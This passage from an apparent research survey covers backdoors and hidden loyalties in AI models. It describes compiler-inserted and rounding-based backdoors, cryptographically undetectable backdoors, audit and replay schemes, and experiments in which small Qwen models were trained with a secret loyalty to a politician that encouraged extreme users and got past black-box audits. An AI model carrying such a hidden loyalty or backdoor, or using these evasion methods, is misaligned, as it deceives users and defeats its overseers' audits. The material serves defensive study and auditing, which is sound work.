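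Other software also comes between training and use. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, list quantization as an example, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. They measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects that together take an AI system from raw data to serving users. Thompson's attack took 99 lines of code, while these projects and their dependencies contain roughly 392 million lines across 11,508 packages.

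### ImpNet

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used open-source deep-learning compiler, so that it inserts a backdoor. The altered compiler translates the network correctly but adds a routine that checks every input for a trigger. The executable returns an answer of the attacker's choosing if the trigger is present, and the network's own answer otherwise. The training data and weights stay clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

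The triggers are patterns of repetition that a person is unlikely to notice. In text, the pattern can be the spacing between uses of the word "and". A model that screened text for harmful content flagged a passage about blowing up buses, but passed a similar one in which the "and"s had the trigger spacing. In an image, the pattern is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels whose colours differ by the smallest possible step.

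A tester is also unlikely to find a trigger by accident. The team searched Wikipedia for their text trigger and found no match. Even a tester who knew the scheme would have about 4.8 million spacings to try, which would stop a casual tester but perhaps not a determined one. The image trigger has 2^300 possibilities, too many to search.

The backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce the model's accuracy. These perfect scores are unsurprising because the network did not have to learn the backdoor. It is an explicit rule added to the network, and such a rule works every time unless it contains a mistake.

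*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short post by the team on Light Blue Touchpaper, presents the result as Thompson's idea applied to machine learning. But ImpNet reproduces only half of his attack. Thompson's compiler corrupted both `login` and the next compiler, whereas ImpNet corrupts only models, so rebuilding TVM from clean source would remove it. For the attack to survive a rebuild, an attacker would have to corrupt the tools that build and run TVM.

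But most users don't rebuild their compilers. An attacker could publish a model in compiled form, distribute a prebuilt copy of the compiler, or offer an honest compiler project a new component, such as support for a new chip, that contains the backdoor code.

Clifford and colleagues checked for the backdoor by hand in an infected copy of BERT, a language model, using a tool called Ghidra to turn its executable back into readable code. The overall structure matched a clean copy, but one function of about 12,000 lines had gained some 600 more, including calls to three routines whose names hinted at their purpose. An attacker could remove those names, and 114 other functions in the file already had none. The team concluded that only someone who knew exactly what to look for would find the backdoor this way.

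They assessed the other defences by argument and did not run them:

- Defences that examine the training data, the weights or the training process look in places the backdoor never touches.
- Adding random noise to an image, or compressing it, might destroy the trigger. An attacker could respond with a sturdier trigger that includes some error correction.
- Running the model twice, once with noise added, and comparing the answers could expose the backdoor. This doubles the cost, and the sturdier trigger would defeat it too.
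- Compiling each layer of the network separately would stop the compiler from seeing both the input and the final output. The backdoor could get round this by copying the trigger from each layer to the next.
- Reading the compiler's source line by line would work if the harmful code were in the source, but few people do it.

The ImpNet paper concludes that nothing reliably stops the attack short of knowing where every part of the system came from. That seems right for someone who has only the compiled model. But an auditor who also has the weights can build TVM from reviewed source, compile the weights again with the same settings, and compare the result with the original executable. This check, known as a reproducible build, should expose ImpNet as long as the compiler is deterministic and the auditor's copy of it is clean.

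### A backdoor that needs no corrupt compiler

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies the model and exploits rounding. Recompiling doesn't help against this attack, because the compiler is already the official, unmodified one.

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A deep-learning compiler reorders many operations to save time, so the compiled model's results differ slightly from the original's.

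Chen and colleagues first measured how much compilation changes a model's outputs in ordinary use. They ran 100 test images through three image classifiers before and after compiling each one with each of three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on an Intel processor and on an NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU). Some outputs differed in every combination, by less than a millionth. The models' labels for the images never changed, which explains why developers treat compilation as harmless.

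The attacker turns such a tiny difference into a backdoor using the simple functions found between the layers of almost all neural networks. Many of these functions output zero until their input passes a threshold. The attacker looks for a trigger and a threshold such that an image with the trigger produces a value just below the threshold in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. The attacker then trains the rest of the network further, so that it gives the attacker's answer when the value passes the threshold and behaves normally otherwise.

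The team tested this on six image classifiers with the same three compilers and both kinds of chip. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it did so between 96.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the combination, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 100%. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also reached a 99% success rate on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

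Four published backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the models before compilation, although they reacted to a conventional backdoor that the team included for comparison. The team did not run the detectors on the compiled models, so the result shows that scanning before compilation is too early, but not whether a later scan would work. A later scan would be harder because many detectors need to calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input, and compiled models usually lack the functions to do this.

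The team tested further training as a defence on three of the models. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, where chance would give about 10%, 10% and 1%. They discussed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a compiler is correct, but did not try it. Existing verification tools look for errors in logic, which do not include rounding.

In the most worrying experiment for an inspector, the team aimed the backdoor at a single compiler. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time when PyTorch's compiler had prepared the model for a GPU, but did no better than chance in the five other combinations of compiler and chip. A developer who knew which compiler the inspectors used could give them a model that behaved well on their machines and badly on the developer's. In Wheeler's method, it helps the tester to choose a compiler that the attacker didn't expect, but an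 inspector facing this attack has to test the same executable that users run, on the same kind of chip.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed the model's answer once it was compiled. They started by adjusting images until the model was almost exactly undecided between two labels, so that the slightest rounding would change its answer. Nobody had planted these patterns, and the search did not aim for any particular answer, so "backdoor" seems too strong a word for them. They do show that a compiled model can agree with the original on 100 ordinary images and still disagree on others.

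All these models are tiny by current standards. Neither paper tests its attack on a large chatbot, where the attacker would need to control long stretches of text instead of a single label.

### Why honest training runs disagree

Training plays the compiler's part for a neural network. Honest developers would fail an adaptation of diverse double-compiling in which an outsider trains the model again on independent equipment, using the developer's declared data and recipe, and compares the weights bit for bit.

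Deliberate randomness is only part of the reason. A developer can publish the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, but this doesn't settle the matter. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn, explain what else gets in the way:

- **Order of addition.** A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Training on many GPUs adds another layer of sums across machines.
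- **Different instructions.** Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once. Others use two operations and round twice.
- **Very small numbers.** Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them.
- **Random numbers.** The same seed produces different sequences on different makers' hardware.
- **Order of the data.** The software that feeds examples to the model often changes their order when the number of machines changes.

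Most frameworks have a "deterministic mode", but it only ensures that a calculation gives the same result when repeated on the same machine, and an outside checker will usually have a different one. Each training update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an early difference in the last digit affects every later update.

A match would still be strong evidence, but an honest developer could almost never produce one, so a mismatch isn't evidence either way. Cesarano and Monperrus draw the same conclusion about hashes, the short codes that people use to confirm that two files are identical. A tester can use a hash to confirm that the weights are the ones the developer signed, but not that the declared training produced them.

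Allowing small differences isn't a safe way out either, since differences of less than a millionth were all that Chen and colleagues needed.

### Looking for unusual differences

Since honest training runs differ, a tester could instead train the model several times from the declared recipe, measure how much the results vary, and check whether the developer's model falls outside that range. This would take several times as much computing as the original training. It might expose a developer who had used a different dataset, but a well-made backdoor changes almost nothing about how the model responds to ordinary inputs, and the tester wouldn't know which unusual inputs to compare.

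Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a statistical method that takes less compute and needs only one run. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so copies of the weights saved during training hold traces of which data the model saw and roughly when. Liu and Sharma (2026) tested this method in *Training Witnesses* and found that it could not reliably detect extra data. If a developer trains on everything it declared plus some poisoned documents, the declared data will still leave the expected traces. Donaghy and colleagues similarly object that a backdoor may need only a few examples.

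### Making training repeatable

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that the differences can also be removed. The trainer calculates with more digits than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and tells the auditor which way it rounded. This produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

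Donaghy and colleagues did this for a model more than ten times larger. They wrote a library of mathematical operations that fixes the order of every sum and produces identical bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Where the hardware differs, the library matches the least capable chip. For example, Apple's GPUs treat very small numbers as zero, so the library makes every chip do the same. They also put the training data in a fixed order that does not depend on the number of machines. They used this setup to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs.

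Anyone can download the data and the saved weights, repeat a single training step on a home computer, and compare the result with a published hash. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. At the batch size used for most of the run, there would be roughly 85,000 steps.

This restores the single correct output that Wheeler's test requires. It also offers some of the same protection, because a saboteur who had corrupted NVIDIA's chips would have to corrupt Apple's in a matching way. But every volunteer relies on the same arithmetic library from the company that trained the model, and the report's conclusion describes that library as proprietary. If the library were corrupt, the original run and all the repeats could agree on a wrong result, as can happen with rebuilds that share a corrupt compiler. Outsiders could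 address this by writing a second library that follows the same published order of operations.

Training was about five times slower than with ordinary PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs, and nearly seven times slower on eight. The gap narrowed with more machines partly because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch, so it might narrow less for a developer with a faster network. To limit the slowdown, the team also trained with low-precision numbers, and the model was somewhat worse at predicting text than a comparison model trained in the usual way. A company spending heavily on its next flagship model would be unlikely to accept slower training and a worse model voluntarily.

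### Records of the process

Checking takes less work if the developer keeps records during training and an auditor repeats a random sample of the steps. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) designed such a system for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. It is meant for a client who hires a provider and wants to know that the provider followed instructions. The provider records a hash for every step, which commits it to the details, and periodically saves the complete state of the training. The auditor randomly picks the steps to repeat only after training has ended and the provider has sealed the whole record, so the provider can't alter the records of those steps before they are checked.

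The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many steps the provider altered. If a run has *N* steps, of which *k* would fail a check, and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

`1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)`

where `C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor has a 5% chance of catching one bad step, 23% of catching at least one of five, and 41% of catching at least one of ten.

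Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating checks on steps where the provider's reported figures looked unusual, such as a sudden jump in the error score. When the provider had cheated by changing the learning rate (the size of each update), this cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the provider had skipped updates, the figures showed little sign of it, and the audit took 38% longer than random sampling. The team set the number of checks using knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A dishonest provider can also report figures that look normal.

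Liu and Sharma apply a similar idea to training a model from scratch. Their software runs alongside the training program. After each update, it quickly computes a fingerprint of the weights and adds it, with a hash of the data, to a signed chain of records. The fingerprints make it difficult to swap in different weights between updates. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change.

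In their experiments, this caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace training data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But the experiments spread the altered data evenly over the training run. If 1% of updates are checked, a hundred altered updates all go unnoticed about 37% of the time, and a single one goes unnoticed 99% of the time. A trainer could therefore reduce the risk of detection by putting the poisoned documents into a few updates, though the effect on the model might not last.

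| Work | Size of model | What the checker repeats | Cost to the trainer | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | Any step, on many kinds of hardware | About 5 times the training time | The company's arithmetic library |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion | 1% of updates | Up to 1.19 times the training time | A sealed program on the trainer's own machine |
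| Xia and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion, fine-tuning only | Steps drawn after the record is sealed | Time and storage to record every step and save regular checkpoints | An auditor who does not collude with the provider |

The last column matters most when the verified party is powerful. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter the program that signs the records, even though the trainer controls the computer it runs on. Scrambling the program's code would probably deter a researcher tempted to exaggerate a result, which is the problem they set out to solve, but a government or a large company could assign a team to unscramble it. Xia and colleagues likewise assume that the provider and auditor do not collude, which is reasonable for a commercial contract but not for a developer that can put pressure on its auditors.

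Cryptography could in principle remove the need for these assumptions. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs too slow for now. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, about 1/200 the size of their largest model.

Even a perfect replay only confirms that the declared data produced the weights. Xia and colleagues say their audit does not cover harmful data that the provider openly declared. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove a model's biases, but argue that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That certainty depends on somebody examining the data, and one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than two thousand years to read the text used to train Open-1B.

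## Hidden loyalties in model weights that audits miss

An auditor who cannot repeat a developer's training run can still examine the resulting model. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends the model inputs and studies its outputs, without seeing the weights or training data. In a white-box audit, the auditor also has the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from both kinds of audit, although their proof for white-box audits covers only very simple networks.

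Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on sample applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to people the bank should reject.

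The proof defines "undetectable" by comparing two procedures, one that trains classifiers honestly and one that produces classifiers with a backdoor, along with the key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the classifier's size, which rules out methods such as trying every possible key. A black-box test can only query the classifier, while a white-box test receives its complete description.

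### A backdoor locked with a signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but cannot feasibly forge one without the secret key.

The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of querying will find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

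An auditor who can read the weights still can't find a working trigger, because the public key does not reveal the signing key. The auditor might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But they showed that retraining may not remove it, because any network can be rewritten as an equivalent one, of similar size and one layer deeper, that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) leaves unchanged. The further training that weakened Chen and colleagues' compiler backdoors would have no effect on such a network.

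### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box result concerns a method called random Fourier features. The trainer builds a network with one hidden layer, fills that layer with random numbers, and trains only the output weights. The network's answer to an input *x* is

`h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )`

Here each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers, ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, *bᵢ* is a random offset, and each *wᵢ* is a trained weight. The sign of the sum determines which of the two categories the model picks.

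A dishonest trainer picks a secret key and draws the *gᵢ* from a rigged distribution, in which ⟨*gᵢ*, key⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

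The rigged numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve to anyone without the key. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new encryption methods on the same kind of problem because they expect that even quantum computers can't solve it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks that use a simpler function than the cosine. This backdoor's security depends on how hard it is to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

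The trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The trainer still uses the client's data and the prescribed algorithm, so a checker who accepted the random numbers and replayed the training would find nothing wrong. The checker could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers, or by having several parties generate them jointly so that they are truly random if at least one party is honest.

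### Do the proofs apply to language models?

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone using an untrusted party's classifier has to accept the risk. This is probably right for black-box audits of language models. The proof, which uses a digital signature to trigger the backdoor, applies to classifiers of any size or design, and a long prompt has room for a signature.

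For white-box audits, the proof needs a hidden layer that keeps its original random numbers. A language model usually has dozens of layers, and developers train all of them, which might erase the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as those made with the key. They construct a stronger backdoor for deep networks, which even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly detect. It lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. But the first layer still has to consist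 of fixed random numbers, and the later layers have to respond smoothly to changes.

A 2024 extension covers some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing useful. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical, and note that the honest models in the comparison would also have to contain scrambled programs. Ordinary language models don't, so an auditor who found one inside a model would have good reason to be suspicious. Nobody has proved that a developer can hide a backdoor in a normally trained language model from an auditor who has its weights, but there is also no reliable way to find one.

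### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, turned this idea into a game. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set out the rules:

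1. The attacker chooses an original function *f*, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, and differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

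A defender can do better than chance only if the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, either function could equally well be the original.

When the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

`max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))`

The Θ omits a constant factor. The number *d*, called the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the permitted kind can label yes and no in every possible combination. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of weights. The defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. For it to work on a network with a billion weights, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one ordinary input in a billion.

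Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against. The defender trains a fresh model on *m* examples of the suspect model's answers. The fresh model's error rate is around *d/m*, and the chance that the examples include an altered answer is around *m·ε*. Both are small only if *m* is much larger than *d* and much smaller than 1/ε, and the rarer the backdoor, the wider that range is. The defender trains several models this way and takes a vote of their answers on the input at hand. If the result differs from the suspect model's answer, that input is probably the trigger.

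The results are worse for a defender with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues used obfuscation to show that an attacker can defeat every efficient defender when the functions can be any reasonably sized circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. They also found a fast defence for decision trees, a much simpler kind of model. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post explaining the work, ARC doubts that the voting method would transfer to an AI that behaves well in training and waits for a chance to misbehave, because nothing would make its trigger random. The method has the same weakness against a human controller, who can choose a trigger unlike any ordinary input.

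ARC's post also points out that the attacker uses a secret key to build the backdoor, and that a defender with that key could easily spot it. So watching a model being trained may help, even when the finished weights reveal nothing.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could try to neutralize a backdoor in a suspect model without first detecting it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This cancels the backdoor if the alterations are much larger than the change the key makes. An attacker who knows how large the alterations will be can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change.

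Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a method that avoids this weakness for some tasks. They introduce it with a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15% of problems wrong. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and a user wants to add 3 and 4. The user picks a random number, say 10, and asks for 3 + 10, which is 13, and 4 − 10, which wraps around from −6 to 94. The user then asks for 13 + 94, which is 107, or 7 after dropping the first digit. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely. Corrupting the program's answer to 3 + 4 would not change the result, because the user never asks the program for that sum.

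Their proofs apply the idea to models whose correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, or depend mainly on a few features of the input. The proofs rely only on assumptions about the model that can be checked directly, and the user doesn't need its weights. But the user has to know that the correct answers have this structure, as they do for addition. Nobody knows of a formula for the correct reply to a request for legal advice. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

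Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add examples to a model's training data cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. The added examples are labelled to show which inputs should trigger the backdoor, and the attack works only if the model learns the rule that separates those inputs from others. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training.

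This helps investigators who have collected some triggers after an incident, but not an auditor who has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor from detecting that one exists. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or rig the random numbers. A developer can do either, unlike an outsider who plants documents on the web.

### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that Rice's theorem makes it impossible, even in principle, to certify an AI system. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) applies this to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, citing proofs that they can carry out any computation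 given enough precision or room to work.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that can tell whether any given program has a backdoor, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A program that prints "no" and stops plainly has no backdoor, and computer scientists can prove that a particular sorting program correctly sorts every list. An inspector could also refuse to approve any system that comes without a proof, so the developer would have to build one that can be proved safe.

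The theorem also requires programs with no limit on their memory or running time. If a model has fixed weights and a maximum length for prompts and answers, there are only finitely many prompts, so testing them all is logically possible. In practice it would take far too much computation, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens.

Agarwal's main conclusion, which is milder than the popular argument, is that no certification method can be sound (never passing a bad system), general (covering every input and passing every good system) and fast all at once, though any two of these are possible together. However, Agarwal defines alignment by behaviour alone, as Rice's theorem requires, and then contradicts that definition by assuming that two models with identical behaviour on every input can differ in alignment. The narrower point that checking every input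 takes too long doesn't depend on either the definition or the assumption.

The 2022 backdoor theorem is more troubling for an inspector than Rice's theorem, because it shows that an attacker can deliberately produce hard cases. No efficient test can tell a backdoored cosine network from an honest one, so an efficient test that never passed a backdoored network would also fail almost every honest one. To pass only the honest networks, an inspector would need evidence from outside the network, such as a record of where the random numbers came from.

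### What makes a loyalty different from a backdoor

The backdoors in these proofs make a classifier give a wrong answer. A controller who wants political or commercial power might want something more flexible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intentionally gave a model and did not disclose. The actor it serves is the principal, who might be a government, a company or an executive. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from a research organisation, the paper sorts loyalties along two dimensions:

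- **Activation breadth.** At the narrow end, a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a password, switches the loyalty on. At the broad end, the model continually judges whether the situation offers an opportunity.
- **Action breadth.** At the narrow end, the model does one thing fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular security flaw into code. At the broad end, it works out for itself what would help the principal.

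A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is much like an ordinary backdoor. The post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why a broad one would be harder to find with existing tools. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, looks for the shortcut that a fixed trigger creates, which is an unusually small change to inputs that pushes them all towards the same answer. A broad loyalty may have no such shortcut, because it has no single trigger or response.

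However, an auditor can guess who the principal might be. Only a limited number of states, companies and people have the means and motive to corrupt a leading model, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost any string of characters. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time those companies automate their own research. An auditor can list all the suspects and test the model for loyalty to each, although each test takes many conversations.

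No public case fully fits the definition of a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, Musk's company, said the behaviour was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but a deliberate loyalty might look much the same from outside.

### Lamerton and Roger's audits

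In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger reported what they describe as the first models built to study narrow secret loyalties. They took three freely available Qwen-2.5 language models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and trained each to favour a particular politician, whom they don't name. If a user showed signs of extreme views and wanted to take drastic action that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged them. In other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant and refused such requests.

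The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the conversations. It agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases and wrongly flagged the other five, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

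Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without using their weights, and varied how much the auditor knew. They used five fixed methods:

- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a supposedly private note in which it plans its answer
- prompting it as a plain text predictor, without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

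Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, and a person checked every apparent success.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the name of the principal | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |
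| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Left out of the main comparison, because little remains to discover |

A method that reveals the loyalty in one answer out of ten would still find nothing in 30 answers about 4% of the time, so one result of zero is weak evidence that a method doesn't work. But the three models gave 1,350 answers at the first three levels and none revealed the loyalty, which is unlikely to be bad luck. The auditors may still have asked the wrong questions, since they had only ten prompts for each method.

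The level 3 result is the most discouraging. These auditors knew what kind of user to imitate but still failed because they didn't know whom that user should support. At level 4, asking directly worked best, revealing the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers. Starting the model's answer or private note for it never worked on these three models, even with the principal's name.

An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. Up to level 4, its scores for the loyal models were mostly indistinguishable from those for the original Qwen models. At level 5, human readers found the loyalty in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest loyal model, 10 of 20 with the middle one and 8 of 20 with the largest. However, the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, perhaps because a small model goes along with an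 extreme user whoever the user supports.

A fair test therefore needs a comparison. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the middle-sized model with four other politicians' names, and the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In principle, an auditor could do this for every plausible principal and every plausible condition. With 100 of each, 20 conversations per pair would total 200,000. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. A government could probably afford one of that size, but it couldn't know whether its lists included the right pair.

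The experiment leaves it uncertain how far the failure extends. The loyalty appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations that resembled its training, so some audits may have missed it because it was fragile. A fragile loyalty is also less useful to its principal. The models were also small and made by two researchers. A well-funded attacker could probably build a more reliable loyalty, but the auditors of a leading model would also have more time and better tools.

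### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success auditing the training data than the models. They mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations, making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of each mixture. Models trained on these mixtures showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the relevant conversations, and the fixed audit methods did even worse than before, revealing it in at most one answer in 30 at level 4. They had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

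| Share of loyalty examples | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, loyalty examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger call this a primary line of defence and argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. The numbers are too small to establish how well it works, but at face value, the monitor appears to have given its top rating to about 40% of the loyalty examples and 2% of the harmless conversations. If an attacker spread 50,000 loyalty examples through 500 million conversations, the monitor would flag about 20,000 of them at those rates, along with 10 million harmless conversations. Lamerton and Roger didn't test whether a model would still learn the loyalty from such diluted examples.

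The amount of data needed does favour the defender. Fewer than a thousand examples were enough to train the middle-sized model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence every time, while the loyalty took roughly 60,000 to reach 70%. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicted such a gap, reasoning that a model has to learn who the principal is and what would help them, and that the extra data gives a filter more chances to catch something. But the post also warns that a model can pick up attitudes from data that looks innocent, which a monitor looking for suspicious content would miss.

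### Who holds the evidence

In an earlier experiment, access to the weights and training data changed the outcome of an audit. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind game in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, with different kinds of access, tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Auditors with access to the weights could recover hidden objectives using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

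The two studies used different models and hid different things, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods but encourage others to try them on their models. They point out that simple measurements of internal activity have exposed some deliberately backdoored models, though it is unknown whether such measurements would work on a model trained to evade them. The conference abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* calls white-box auditing and data monitoring "likely necessary complements" to black-box methods.

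If so, an outside auditor depends on the developer for nearly everything useful. Anyone with an account can question a model, but the developer normally keeps the weights, the training data, the record of the training run and the source of its random numbers. When a developer publishes the weights, as Qwen's did, auditors can examine them but still lack the rest.

This matters less when the developer is the victim. A company worried about a rogue employee or poisoned web documents can monitor its own data and examine its own weights, and has every reason to do it well. But a developer under suspicion can remove the loyalty examples before handing over the data, leaving the auditor to read half a billion harmless conversations. Replaying the training could expose this, but few developers would willingly pay for it. A developer could also give the auditor a clean set of weights and use a different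 set to serve customers.

An auditor who obtained the genuine data would still need help reading it. Lamerton and Roger used one Claude model to monitor the data and another to judge the conversations. That was reasonable for a study of Qwen, but an auditor investigating Anthropic, which makes Claude, would have to use something else. Another company's model could also be unsafe, because researchers have shown that an attacker can plant backdoors in the classifiers meant to screen AI systems for harm.

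## AI models that train and check other AI models

A backdoor in an AI model can copy itself as Thompson's did only if the model helps to make its successor. Today's leading models do this in at least four ways:

- **Writing code.** Models write software that developers use to prepare training data and run the training.
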